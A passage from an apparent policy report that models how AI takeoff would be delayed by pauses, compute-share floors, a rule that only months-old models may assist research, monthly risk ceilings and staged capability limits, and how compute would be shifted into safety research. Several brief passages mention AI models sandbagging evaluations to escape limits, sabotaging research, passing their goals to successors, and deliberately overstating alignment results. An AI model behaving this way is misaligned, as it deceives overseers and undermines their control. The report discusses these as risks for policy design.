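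Gan's pauses last for a set number of months, but the end of OpenAI's September pause depended on whether its safeguards worked. According to Condon, OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Some future pauses may be very brief. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that require staff to stop a training run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm.

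Repeated short pauses could add up, but each causes little delay if the developer then resumes its usual pace. In Gan's baseline, even a complete two-week stop at the Automated Coder level would delay the finish by only about five days.

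## Limits on research compute, research models and monthly risk

A pause holds a developer at one capability level. The other main proposals let capability research continue but limit the compute it uses, the AI models that assist it, the risk it creates or the capability it may reach. Two such limits can delay top-expert-dominating AI by the same number of months but add that time at very different capability levels.

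After any stopgap pause, the AI Futures Project would limit either compute or research models. It would adopt a risk limit once assessors could apply it competently.

### Compute floors

A compute floor is a minimum share of compute that a developer must devote to some use. In the AI Futures Project's example, developers must devote 70 percent to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for training, experiments and running AI researchers. They would have to publish the safety research, so they would have little reason to pass off capability research as safety work. The project still expects some of the safety research to improve capability, as much as another 5 percent of compute would. The effective share for capability research is then 10 percent, the same as if customers got 90 percent and safety research got nothing.

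The project ran this limit through its own takeoff model, with the floors starting at the Automated Coder, and published the results as charts. Dates are easier to derive from Gan's equation, which has an exact solution when the research share is constant. Cutting the share from x₀ to x divides research capacity by the slowdown factor

M = (x₀ / x)^ε

The research clock then runs at 1/M of its normal rate. A capability that a full-speed developer reaches at month t₀ arrives at month

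t = 12 · log₂[1 + M · (2^(t₀/12) − 1)]

With the baseline elasticity of one half, a cut from 50 to 10 percent makes M the square root of 5, or 2.24. t₀ is 18 at the end of the takeoff period, so the expression in square brackets is 1 + 2.24 × 1.83 = 5.09, and t is 28.2 months.

| Research share | Slowdown factor | Finish | Delay of the finish | Added time in the upper half | Largest possible delay |
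|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.24 | Month 28.2 | 10.2 months | 0.8 months | 13.9 months |
| 7.7 percent | 2.55 | Month 30.0 | 12.0 months | 0.9 months | 16.2 months |
| 5 percent | 3.16 | Month 33.1 | 15.1 months | 1.0 months | 19.9 months |

Gan reports the finish date for 7.7 percent, a share he chose because it uses exactly a year of lead. This report calculates the rest of the table with his formula and baseline values. The first and last rows differ by five months because of the assumed leakage from safety research. If publication prevented that leakage entirely, the AI Futures Project's floors would delay the finish by 15 months instead of 10.

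Most of the added time comes early. With a 7.7 percent share, 9.5 of the 12 months fall in the first quarter of the capability range, 1.6 in the second, 0.6 in the third and 0.3 in the last. The lower half therefore accounts for about 11 months, while the upper half takes 3.8 months instead of 2.9. At the Automated Coder milestone, the limited developer moves at 39 percent of full speed. By the halfway point, its total compute has grown about twentyfold, and it moves at 75 percent of the speed of a developer that never slowed down.

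Compute growth also puts an upper limit on the delay. A cut from 50 to 7.7 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 6.5, and total compute takes 16.2 months to grow that much. The limited developer therefore always has as much research compute as a full-speed developer had 16.2 months earlier. It can never fall quite that far behind, because it also made some progress in its first 16.2 months. In general,

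largest possible delay = 6 months · log₂(x₀ / x)

where six months is the doubling time of compute. The research elasticity cancels out, and so does the length of takeoff. A slower takeoff would bring the delay closer to the limit but could not push it past 16.2 months.

To gain more time, a government would have to keep cutting the share of compute used for research or limit the absolute amount. If research compute stayed fixed at 10 percent of the compute the developer had when it reached the Automated Coder milestone, while its total compute kept growing, the takeoff period would last 71 months, compared with 28 under a constant 10 percent share. The fixed limit would be much harder to sustain, because by the end almost none of the developer's chips would be doing capability research.

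The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits as an option but recommends percentage limits that the government would adjust as it measures capability. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Developers might train their models to do badly on such tests to avoid stricter limits. The project thinks auditors could catch this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by checking the developers' own training work.

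A developer could also respond by buying more chips. Gan notes that a limit on the research share gives it a reason to keep investing until it regains its old speed. The floors might help pay for the chips, since customers would get 70 percent of compute instead of the baseline 45. If total compute doubled every five months instead of six, the delay from a 10 percent research share would fall from 10.2 months to 7.6.

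### Older models for AI research

The AI Futures Project's alternative to compute floors leaves the research share alone. Developers could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In Gan's version, the productivity of research depends on the frontier as it stood ℓ months ago:

dF/dt = φ(F(t − ℓ)) · (xK)^ε

During the first ℓ months after the Automated Coder, researchers therefore work with models from before that milestone. Gan represents these weaker models by extending the full-speed path backwards in time.

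| Models allowed for AI research | Finish | Delay of the finish | Added time in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 14 days old | Month 18.7 | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
| At least 3 months old | Month 21.5 | 3.5 months | 1.5 months |
| At least 9 months old | Month 25.6 | 7.6 months | 3.1 months |
| At least 21 months old | Month 30 | 12 months | 4.7 months |
| Never better than the Automated Coder | Month 30.1 | 12.1 months | 6.3 months |

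Gan gives only the 21-month lag, which he chose so that it would use up a year of lead. The other rows and the entire last column are new calculations with his equation. About two fifths of the delay from the nine-month rule falls in the upper half. Limiting the research share to about 15 percent would give the same finish date in this model, but would add only 0.6 months in the upper half.

At the Automated Coder milestone, when models still improve slowly, the nine-month rule slows research by only 17 percent, while a 10 percent research share slows it by 55 percent. A short lag can delay the finish by more than its own length because each late model also delays its successors. A long lag delays the finish by less than its own length because the developer's compute grows in the meantime.

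The last row shows a fixed capability limit for research models, a variant the AI Futures Project mentions in a footnote. Like a 7.7 percent research share, it uses up one year of lead, but it adds seven times as much time in the upper half. The project thinks one country could sustain such a limit only if the limit were fairly high.

The effect of these rules depends on the feedback loop in which better models speed up research. Without that loop, φ would be constant and even a 21-month lag would cause no delay. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect the rule to cause little delay. It also likes that the public would have each model before the developer's own researchers did. The lag would also delay any attempt by an AI to sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

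To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide which uses of a new model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project would prefer exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, unless developers could exploit them. Without an exception for safety research, the extra months at high capability would be less useful, because alignment researchers would also have to use old models.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but makes a speed limit on self-improvement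 one of five principles for legislation.

In Gan's baseline, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the finish by about three weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by roughly two and a half to three and a half months. These estimates assume that capability rises smoothly, though real models arrive months apart, and that improvement is as rapid as in late takeoff. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If so, a complete ban on AI assistance would only about halve the present pace, and a two-week wait can remove only a small part of that assistance.

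### A ceiling on monthly risk

Under a risk ceiling, outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period, and the company would have to keep it below a limit. The ceiling would not set a pace directly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. For comparison, it notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

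To turn a ceiling into months, Gan needs an equation for the danger:

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The state hazard, h, is the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. The step hazard, k, is the danger from each gain in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Safety knowledge, S, measures the accumulated results of safety research, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

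When the danger reaches the ceiling c, the developer slows to the fastest pace that keeps it there:

dF/dt = (c · e^S − h(F)) / k(F)

The developer moves the freed research compute into safety research. As S grows, the developer may advance again, so its pace depends on how quickly safety research produces results. Stopping capability research altogether removes the step hazard but not the state hazard, so if the model already in use is too dangerous, the developer stays above the ceiling until it has learned more about safety.

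Gan sets the ceiling on monthly risk at 4.92 percent for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, because that level delays takeoff by exactly 12 months in his baseline. A developer at full speed would first exceed this ceiling at month 13.1, when capability is about 0.35. The ceiling therefore causes no delay in the first third of the capability range, where a constant research share causes most of its delay.

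Gan fits the baseline productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgment that a risk-based regime could reduce the chance of losing control from 75 percent to about 40 percent. At that baseline, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Nobody has measured the true figure, and the delay is very sensitive to it.

| Productivity of safety research | Lead used if full-speed risk stays at 75 percent | Lead used if models are as dangerous as in the baseline |
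|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | 25 months | 33 months |
| A quarter | 52 months | 76 months |

The columns differ because a full-speed developer has less protection when research is less productive. In the middle column, Gan keeps that developer's total risk at 75 percent, which requires assuming that the models themselves are less dangerous. In the right-hand column, the models are as dangerous as before, and the full-speed risk rises to 94 percent at half the baseline productivity. A slower takeoff would hardly change the middle column. With a 36-month takeoff and the ceiling reset so that the baseline uses a year of lead, the delays are 26 months at half the baseline productivity and 53 months at a quarter.

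Some of this delay comes from the simple rule that Gan uses to stay under the ceiling. A developer that did more safety research early on could comply sooner, but not in less than 17.2 months at the baseline productivity. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if all compute goes to safety research. At half the baseline productivity the minimum is 34.4 months, so even the fastest compliant developer would finish 16 months later than one going at full speed.

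A government may therefore be unable to promise both low risk and a short delay. If productivity is below 57 percent of the baseline, no schedule in Gan's model satisfies this ceiling and finishes within a year of the full-speed date. With compute floors, by contrast, the government knows the finish date in advance but not how much danger will remain then.

The AI Futures Project still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its options. A company that caught a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model, not just slow down. A company could also be allowed to move faster if it used a safer but less efficient design. A risk ceiling requires assessors who can quantify existential risk. METR already assesses risk at several AI companies, but its published risk report contains no such numbers. Companies would press assessors for low estimates,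 and a government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is harder to abuse in that way because it is the same for every company.

### Staged capability limits

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limiting capability itself. They want AI companies to agree on how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman describes the limits as relative to people and says they could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

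In a takeoff model, this proposal amounts to a series of pauses, each lasting until the safeguards are ready. The proposal does not specify their length, so any number of months is an assumption. Suppose a developer in Gan's baseline had to stop at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the capability range, needed four months each time to satisfy the other developers, and then returned to its usual research share. By this report's own calculation with Gan's pause formula, it would finish at month 28.2, the same as under a constant 10 percent research share. The upper half of the capability range would take 9.8 months with the pauses, compared with 3.7 under the constant share and 2.9 in the baseline. The developer would use at most 10.6 months of its lead, just after the last stop.

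The result depends on where the stops come. If all three came in the lower half, the developer would cross the upper half faster than it would have without stopping, because of the compute it had accumulated. Safeguards might also take much longer than four months at the higher levels, which would make the delay as open-ended as under a strict risk ceiling.

The companies would need a common measure to tell when a model had reached a step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity a week before Altman and Brockman's proposal, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity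 takes little compute to calculate and is a single number, which is convenient for an agreement among competitors.

However, perplexity might not measure everything that makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more capable.

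Measurement errors would matter most near the end of takeoff, when a full-speed developer in Gan's baseline covers roughly a quarter of the capability range in a month. A developer that continued for an extra month at that stage because of a faulty measure could pass an entire step before anyone noticed.

### When to start a cap

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should begin by roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to begin sooner. Some think aggressive limits would already be clearly beneficial, while others expect them to be neutral or only slightly good.

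The table uses Gan's equation to show how the effect of cutting the research share to 10 percent, and keeping it there, depends on when the cut happens. The figures are this report's own calculations, and the first row assumes that the equation also holds in the year before the Automated Coder.

| Cap begins | Delay of the finish | Added time in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the Automated Coder | 12.2 months | 0.3 months |
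| At the Automated Coder | 10.2 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months after | 8.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 12 months after | 5.3 months | 2.2 months |

An early cap mostly delays the start of takeoff. If the cap starts a year before the Automated Coder, that milestone comes 8.3 months later and takeoff lasts 21.8 months, compared with 28.2 months if the cap starts at the milestone. The AI Futures Project describes the same trade-off and thinks it could be good or bad, depending on which capability levels are dangerous. If only very capable models are dangerous, the trade-off favours starting the cap later.

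The case for starting early therefore rests mainly on factors the equation omits. One is the danger that a government that waits will act too late or not at all. The AI Futures Project expects early limits to set a precedent and give regulators practice. Early limits could also give American companies time to improve their security before they develop very capable models, which might otherwise be stolen.

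Some of these benefits do not require a severe cap. All members of the AI Futures Project support trying moderate limits immediately, so that auditors can learn to check how companies use their compute. Anthropic is already accepting some delay voluntarily. Besides adopting the 14-day wait, it postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times.

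How much an early start would slow progress also depends on the type of limit. A 10 percent research share more than halves a developer's speed from the first day, whether or not its models are dangerous yet. A government could introduce the nine-month rule or a risk ceiling before the Automated Coder with much less effect on early progress, since both slow a developer mainly in the later part of takeoff. The limit would then already be in force before anyone had to agree that the dangerous part had begun.

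## Moving compute and automated labour into alignment research

A developer that cuts the share of its compute going to capability research can spend the freed compute on safety research. It could also leave capability research alone and take the compute from what it uses to serve customers, a rule Gan calls a safety floor. Proposals for pacing AI often combine the two approaches, but only the cut to capability research slows AI down.

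Moving compute from customers to safety research lets safety researchers get more done each month without delaying any capability. Moving the same compute from capability research gives them the same boost and also some extra time, because capability research then reaches every later milestone more slowly.

If a developer in Gan's baseline raises its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent for the whole takeoff period, safety research advances about 36 percent faster than usual, whether the increase comes from the share for customers or the share for capability research. If it comes from the customer share, takeoff still lasts 18 months, and researchers learn as much as they normally would in 24.5 months. If it comes from capability research, takeoff lasts 19.2 months, and they learn as much as they normally would in 26.2 months. In both cases, most of the gain comes from faster safety research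 rather than a longer takeoff.

The extra months matter more when the cut is severe. The AI Futures Project's compute floors would put 25 percent of compute into safety research. Safety research would then advance 62 percent faster than usual, and takeoff would last about 28 months. Researchers would learn as much as they normally would in 46 months, and more than half of that gain would come from the delay.

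### Diminishing returns to safety compute

These conversions rest on a formula that Gan assumes for the effect of the safety share, s:

learning per month, relative to the usual rate = ½ + ½ · √(s / 5 percent)

Half of the usual rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety, so a developer must quadruple that share to double this half. A developer that spent all its compute on safety would have 20 times the usual share but would learn only 2.74 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √20).

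| Safety share | Learning per month, relative to usual | Time to halve all later danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.50 | 16.1 months |
| 5 percent (usual) | 1.00 | 8.0 months |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 6.7 months |
| 25 percent | 1.62 | 5.0 months |
| 55 percent | 2.16 | 3.7 months |
| 100 percent | 2.74 | 2.9 months |

According to the formula, researchers in a 12-month pause with safety, where the safety share rises to 55 percent, learn as much as they normally would in 26 months. In an all-inference pause of the same length, they learn as much as they normally would in six months.

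Nobody has measured this curve. The square root may be too pessimistic if safety researchers have many good experiments waiting for chips, and too optimistic if they are short of ideas. The formula also counts only the share of compute, not the amount, so researchers with a constant 5 percent share learn no more per month at the end of a full-speed takeoff than at the start, even though the developer's total compute grows eightfold. In one of Gan's variants, the second half of the formula also grows with the square root of total compute. This lowers the chance of losing control at full speed from 75 percent to 59 percent, and raising the safety share to 14.5 percent by taking compute from customers lowers it further, to 35 percent.

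### Who should give up the compute

Gan's paper on allocation describes a hypothetical regulator who decides how one developer divides its compute. The regulator aims to minimize the chance of a loss of control, but no capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a limited amount of service, which Gan calls the service budget.

The value of the service depends on how much compute customers get and how good the models are. Returns diminish, so the first cut hurts customers less than later ones. The main service budget is 11.5 percent of what customers would receive during takeoff at full speed, or about 2.1 months of average service. If the cut is constant, this budget allows the customer share to fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, which yields the 14.8 percent safety share.

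Shifting resources from capability research to safety also affects customers, because better models reach them later. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of takeoff by about three days, but it removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what happens when takeoff ends and the developer can offer customers the compute it no longer needs for capability research. Customers lose a great deal from each month of delay if they could use that compute at once, but little if they couldn't. Gan calculates a threshold of 63.5 percent for customers' share of compute after takeoff. If their share would be above that, taking extra safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, and if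 it would be below, the reverse is true. Gan's two main cases fall on either side of the threshold, with customers either getting 95 percent of compute after takeoff or staying at 45 percent.

The threshold is sensitive to assumptions about the developer and its customers:

- If more than 64 percent of compute normally goes to capability research, a small cut there causes little delay, and capability research should pay in either case.
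- If research speed responds only weakly to compute, with a research elasticity below 0.31, capability research should also pay in either case.
- If the regulator is willing to take more than 30.2 percent of takeoff-period service from customers, capability research becomes the cheaper source of any further safety compute.
- If the value of service diminishes faster than Gan assumes, taking compute from customers becomes costly sooner. Replacing the square root with a fourth root raises the threshold to 240 percent, which no customer share can reach.

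The length of takeoff hardly matters. The threshold is 60.6 percent for a 9-month takeoff and 60.9 percent for a 36-month one.

At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that a developer like Anthropic should take extra compute for safety from capability research. But not all of that 73 percent is research, and the research share could be below 64 percent.

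### The case for spending early

Gan finds that most of the shift in compute from customers to safety should happen early in takeoff. Under the best two-stage rule, the developer uses 25.8 percent of its compute for safety until capability reaches 0.3, at about month 12, and then returns to 5 percent. A twelve-stage rule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent at the halfway point.

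One reason is that what researchers learn early protects against nearly all of the danger, since most of it comes late in takeoff. The developer also gives up less early on, when it has less compute and weaker models to offer its customers. In Gan's formula, only the share of compute matters, so researchers learn as much from a quarter of a small stock as from a quarter of a large one.

| Rule, with the 11.5 percent service budget | Largest delay | Risk if full speed means 75 percent | Risk if full speed means 25 percent |
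|---|---|---|---|
| Constant safety share, customers pay | None | 57.7 percent | 16.3 percent |
| Two stages, customers pay | None | 52.1 percent | 14.2 percent |
| Twelve stages, customers pay | None | 51.0 percent | 13.8 percent |
| Twelve stages, capability research also pays | 0.5 months | 50.1 percent | 13.4 percent |

The last row covers the case where customers cannot use the freed compute after takeoff. Even then, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. At this budget, the entire fall in risk from 75 to 51 percent happens without slowing AI.

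That changes when the regulator requires customers to give up more compute. With a service budget of 69.1 percent, the best twelve-stage rule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent risk. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk to 21 percent, even if customers could use the freed compute at once, and delays AI by up to 2.8 months. All these percentages depend on how productive safety research is, which has not been measured.

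The AI Futures Project values time late in takeoff partly because smarter AI can do more of the alignment work. Gan's baseline leaves this out. It assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive by the end of takeoff but make safety research no more productive, which is hard to justify if AI does both kinds of research.

Correcting this might not overturn the case for spending early. Under Gan's formula, raising safety compute over time relative to customers' compute could make sense only if safety research became at least 3.2 times as productive during takeoff. On the full-speed path, even a tenfold rise in productivity would not be enough if the danger ended with takeoff, as Gan assumes. If much of the danger came afterwards, a tenfold rise could favour spending more later in takeoff.

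### Safety research that also improves capability

The main objection to funding safety research is that some of it also makes AI more capable. A better way to make models follow instructions, for example, could make them both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate the two because the company doing the research knows far more about it.

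Modest transfers have little effect on dates. Gan's variant and the AI Futures Project's example both assume that safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as ordinary research compute. Under that assumption, taking a 14.8 percent safety share from customers would end takeoff about six days early, while taking it from capability research would cause a delay of 0.9 months instead of 1.2. In the extreme case, where safety compute advanced capability as much as any other research compute, taking it from customers would bring the end of takeoff forward by slightly less than a month, and taking it from capability research would cause no delay.

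Leakage shortens the delay more under strict limits, where little compute officially goes to capability research. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, it cuts the delay from 15 months to 10.

The project's remedy is to require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published the work. Compute donated to outside safety nonprofits would also count towards the minimum.

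However, publication could make the safety research less useful. A company might keep its best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so its researchers would be studying systems unlike the ones it runs. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability. Companies would publish all results and most code, but could withhold secrets such as a model's architecture. The minimum could rise to 25 percent once the rule seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

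In an alternative that the project considers competitive with this one, companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would verify it and estimate how much it could improve each company's best models. This would protect secrets but require the difficult judgments that publication is meant to avoid.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) defines capability research as any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. This definition prevents a company from escaping a cap on capability research by labelling mixed research as safety work. But it could also discourage valuable alignment research that improves capability, because that research would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same limited compute.

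Dean and Larsen propose that companies log all their compute and suggest they might publish a breakdown every two weeks. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could hold up against companies determined to evade a slowdown, but they argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent.

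Current figures are much rougher. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate relies on labels that Gan describes as best-effort. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers divide their compute, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires monitoring and independent audits, but Gan notes that it sets no minimum for safety compute.

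### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

The best-known voluntary commitment of this kind failed. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years, and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount.

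OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had in 2023, not of what it would have later, so even if it had kept its promise, the pledge would soon have been a small share of its total. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every six months, as in Gan's baseline, that amount would have been less than 1 percent of the total after a little over two years.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a more recent 20 percent figure, which is unrelated to the pledge. The figure is the extra compute used to monitor AI systems while they run. Monitoring may catch a dangerous action, but it isn't research into making the next model safer.

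### Moving AI researchers without their experiments

Gan's model has no separate term for AI labour. Its research share covers everything, including training, experiments and running the AI systems that do research, so cutting it reduces them all. The takeoff models of Forethought and the AI Futures Project treat research labour and experiment compute as separate inputs, so a developer in those models could assign half of its automated researchers to alignment and leave its capability experiments running.

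In Forethought's equation, keeping a fraction u of AI labour on capability research multiplies the speed of software progress by u^(λα), where α is the weight on labour. If λ is 0.75 and α is two thirds, then λα is 0.5. Moving half of the labour to alignment then slows progress by 29 percent, so each doubling of software takes 41 percent longer. If the developer also moves half of its experiment compute, the multiplier becomes u^λ and progress slows by 41 percent.

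But the equation assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily, which is disputed. According to Tom's Hardware, Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, argues that a shortage of compute might not slow a software-driven takeoff until its late stages, while Epoch AI replies that progress would stall much sooner if labour and compute depend on each other.

To see what Epoch AI's view would mean for a slowdown, suppose capability researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Halving the labour doubles the thinking time and slows progress by a third. If AI labour then grows tenfold while experiment compute stays fixed, thinking takes only 9 percent of the time, and halving the labour slows progress by just 8 percent. On this view, moving AI researchers to alignment late in takeoff would slow a developer's capability progress only slightly, so it would gain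 very little time for alignment.

The transferred researchers would face the same bottleneck, and many would be waiting for results unless their experiment compute also increased. They could still work on theory, review code or study small models, and some people think much of alignment research is work like this. Other safety research needs a great deal of compute, as the AI Futures Project points out, so extra labour alone would help it much less.

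Estimates of how much extra labour would speed up progress are rough and vary widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it had observed from Mythos, one of its AI models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that researchers would have to work roughly 40 times as fast. Its author guesses 5 times, and puts the AI Futures Project's model at about 8.

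If the same relationships held in reverse, halving the speed of research labour throughout takeoff would slow capability progress by 26 percent on the Redwood author's guess, 21 percent on the AI Futures Project's figure and 12 percent on Anthropic's. In Gan's baseline, these slowdowns would delay the end of takeoff by 3.5, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Moving half of the AI researchers to alignment might delay it even less, since halving the number of researchers working in parallel usually slows progress less than halving the speed of each one.

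The transfer could still greatly increase alignment work. EconoTimes reports that AI-led research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the same week of July, twice as much as safety research used. If none of that 12 percent was already safety work, moving half of it would have doubled the compute for safety.

Another way to move automated labour into alignment is to let developers use their newest models for safety research but only nine-month-old models for capability research. Alignment would then get the best automated researchers. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing the newest models only within the compute set aside for published safety research, so that companies could not use the exception to speed up capability work.

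### How well AI does research

AI systems doing alignment research would have to decide what to investigate as well as write code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls these two parts of building a model research and engineering. AI scores on a benchmark for reproducing research results rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than finding one, because the researcher already knows what to look for.

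The most detailed evidence from inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

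The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence, as Lorica notes, concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging open-ended research.

METR's assessment also concerned research that makes models more capable, and strong results there might not carry over to alignment. Developers can test whether a new training method improves a model's score, but it is much harder to tell whether an alignment method will still work on a more capable model that may be trying to hide its goals. An AI that overstated the results of its alignment research could give a developer false confidence, and an AI with goals of its own might do so deliberately.

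Better evidence on this would be valuable because the effect in Gan's model is large. If AI made all safety research one and a half times as productive, and models were otherwise as dangerous as before, the risk at full speed would fall from 75 to 51 percent, about the same reduction as the best customer-funded rule achieves by giving safety research more compute.

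## How returns to research change the number of months

Almost every delay given so far assumes a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed. The real length depends largely on returns to research. AI that does its own research might get from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI within a few months if discoveries stay easy to find, but it could take years if they quickly become harder. A longer takeoff makes some slowdowns more effective and others less effective.

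### When software progress accelerates without more compute

If the stock of compute is fixed, software progress accelerates when the ratio r = λα/β from Forethought's equation is above 1. Here λα measures how strongly research responds to extra labour, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

If experiment compute stays fixed and software improves by a steady percentage each year, r is the number of times software doubles when research labour doubles once. Under those conditions, labour must grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. This means λα times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. After AI takes over the research, every doubling of software also doubles the labour. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than offsets the extra difficulty,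 and the next doubling comes sooner.

In March 2025, Forethought used past data to roughly estimate r. It compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it and found that efficiency had probably grown faster, which would put r above 1. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a leading algorithm at a given level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 20 months (an invented figure), r would be 20/15, or about 1.3.

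But experiment compute was growing too, so not all of that progress came from researchers' work. Efficiency figures also leave out improvements that made AI smarter rather than just more efficient. In August 2025, Forethought adjusted for both and put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It estimated a chance of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate once AI had automated the research.

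The pace also depends on how fast software is improving at the start. Forethought considers an AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. It estimates from surveys and a simple economic model that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It assumes software had previously doubled every three months, so at the median the first doubling would take about 11 days.

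The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take from that starting point. The calculation uses λα = 0.5 for illustration and omits the upper limit on how good software can get.

| Returns, r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 68 percent longer | 99 months |
| 1 | The same | 3.8 months |
| 1.2 | 6 percent shorter | 2.9 months |
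| 3.6 | 22 percent shorter | 1.6 months |

Compared with r = 1, the highest returns in Forethought's range shorten the takeoff by about two months, and the lowest lengthen it by nearly eight years. Uncertainty about returns therefore produces a long tail of slow takeoffs. The times in the table are inversely proportional to the initial speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 instead of 8 would make them all four times as long.

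Forethought ran many simulations with values drawn from its ranges, and capped total software improvement at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. It found about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years of progress would. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening in four months were about 40 and 10 percent.

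These results measure progress in years at the recent rate, which came from both compute and software. Forethought assumes that each supplied half. The simulations hold compute constant, so three years of total progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress. Growing compute would speed up progress further.

Forethought calls the exact numbers "obviously not to be trusted". It is more confident that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a major change in how AI works.

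New algorithms don't help until a developer has trained a model with them, which can take months. Forethought thinks developers could get around this delay by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. It would still slow them down, because gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model.

### Forecasts of takeoff length

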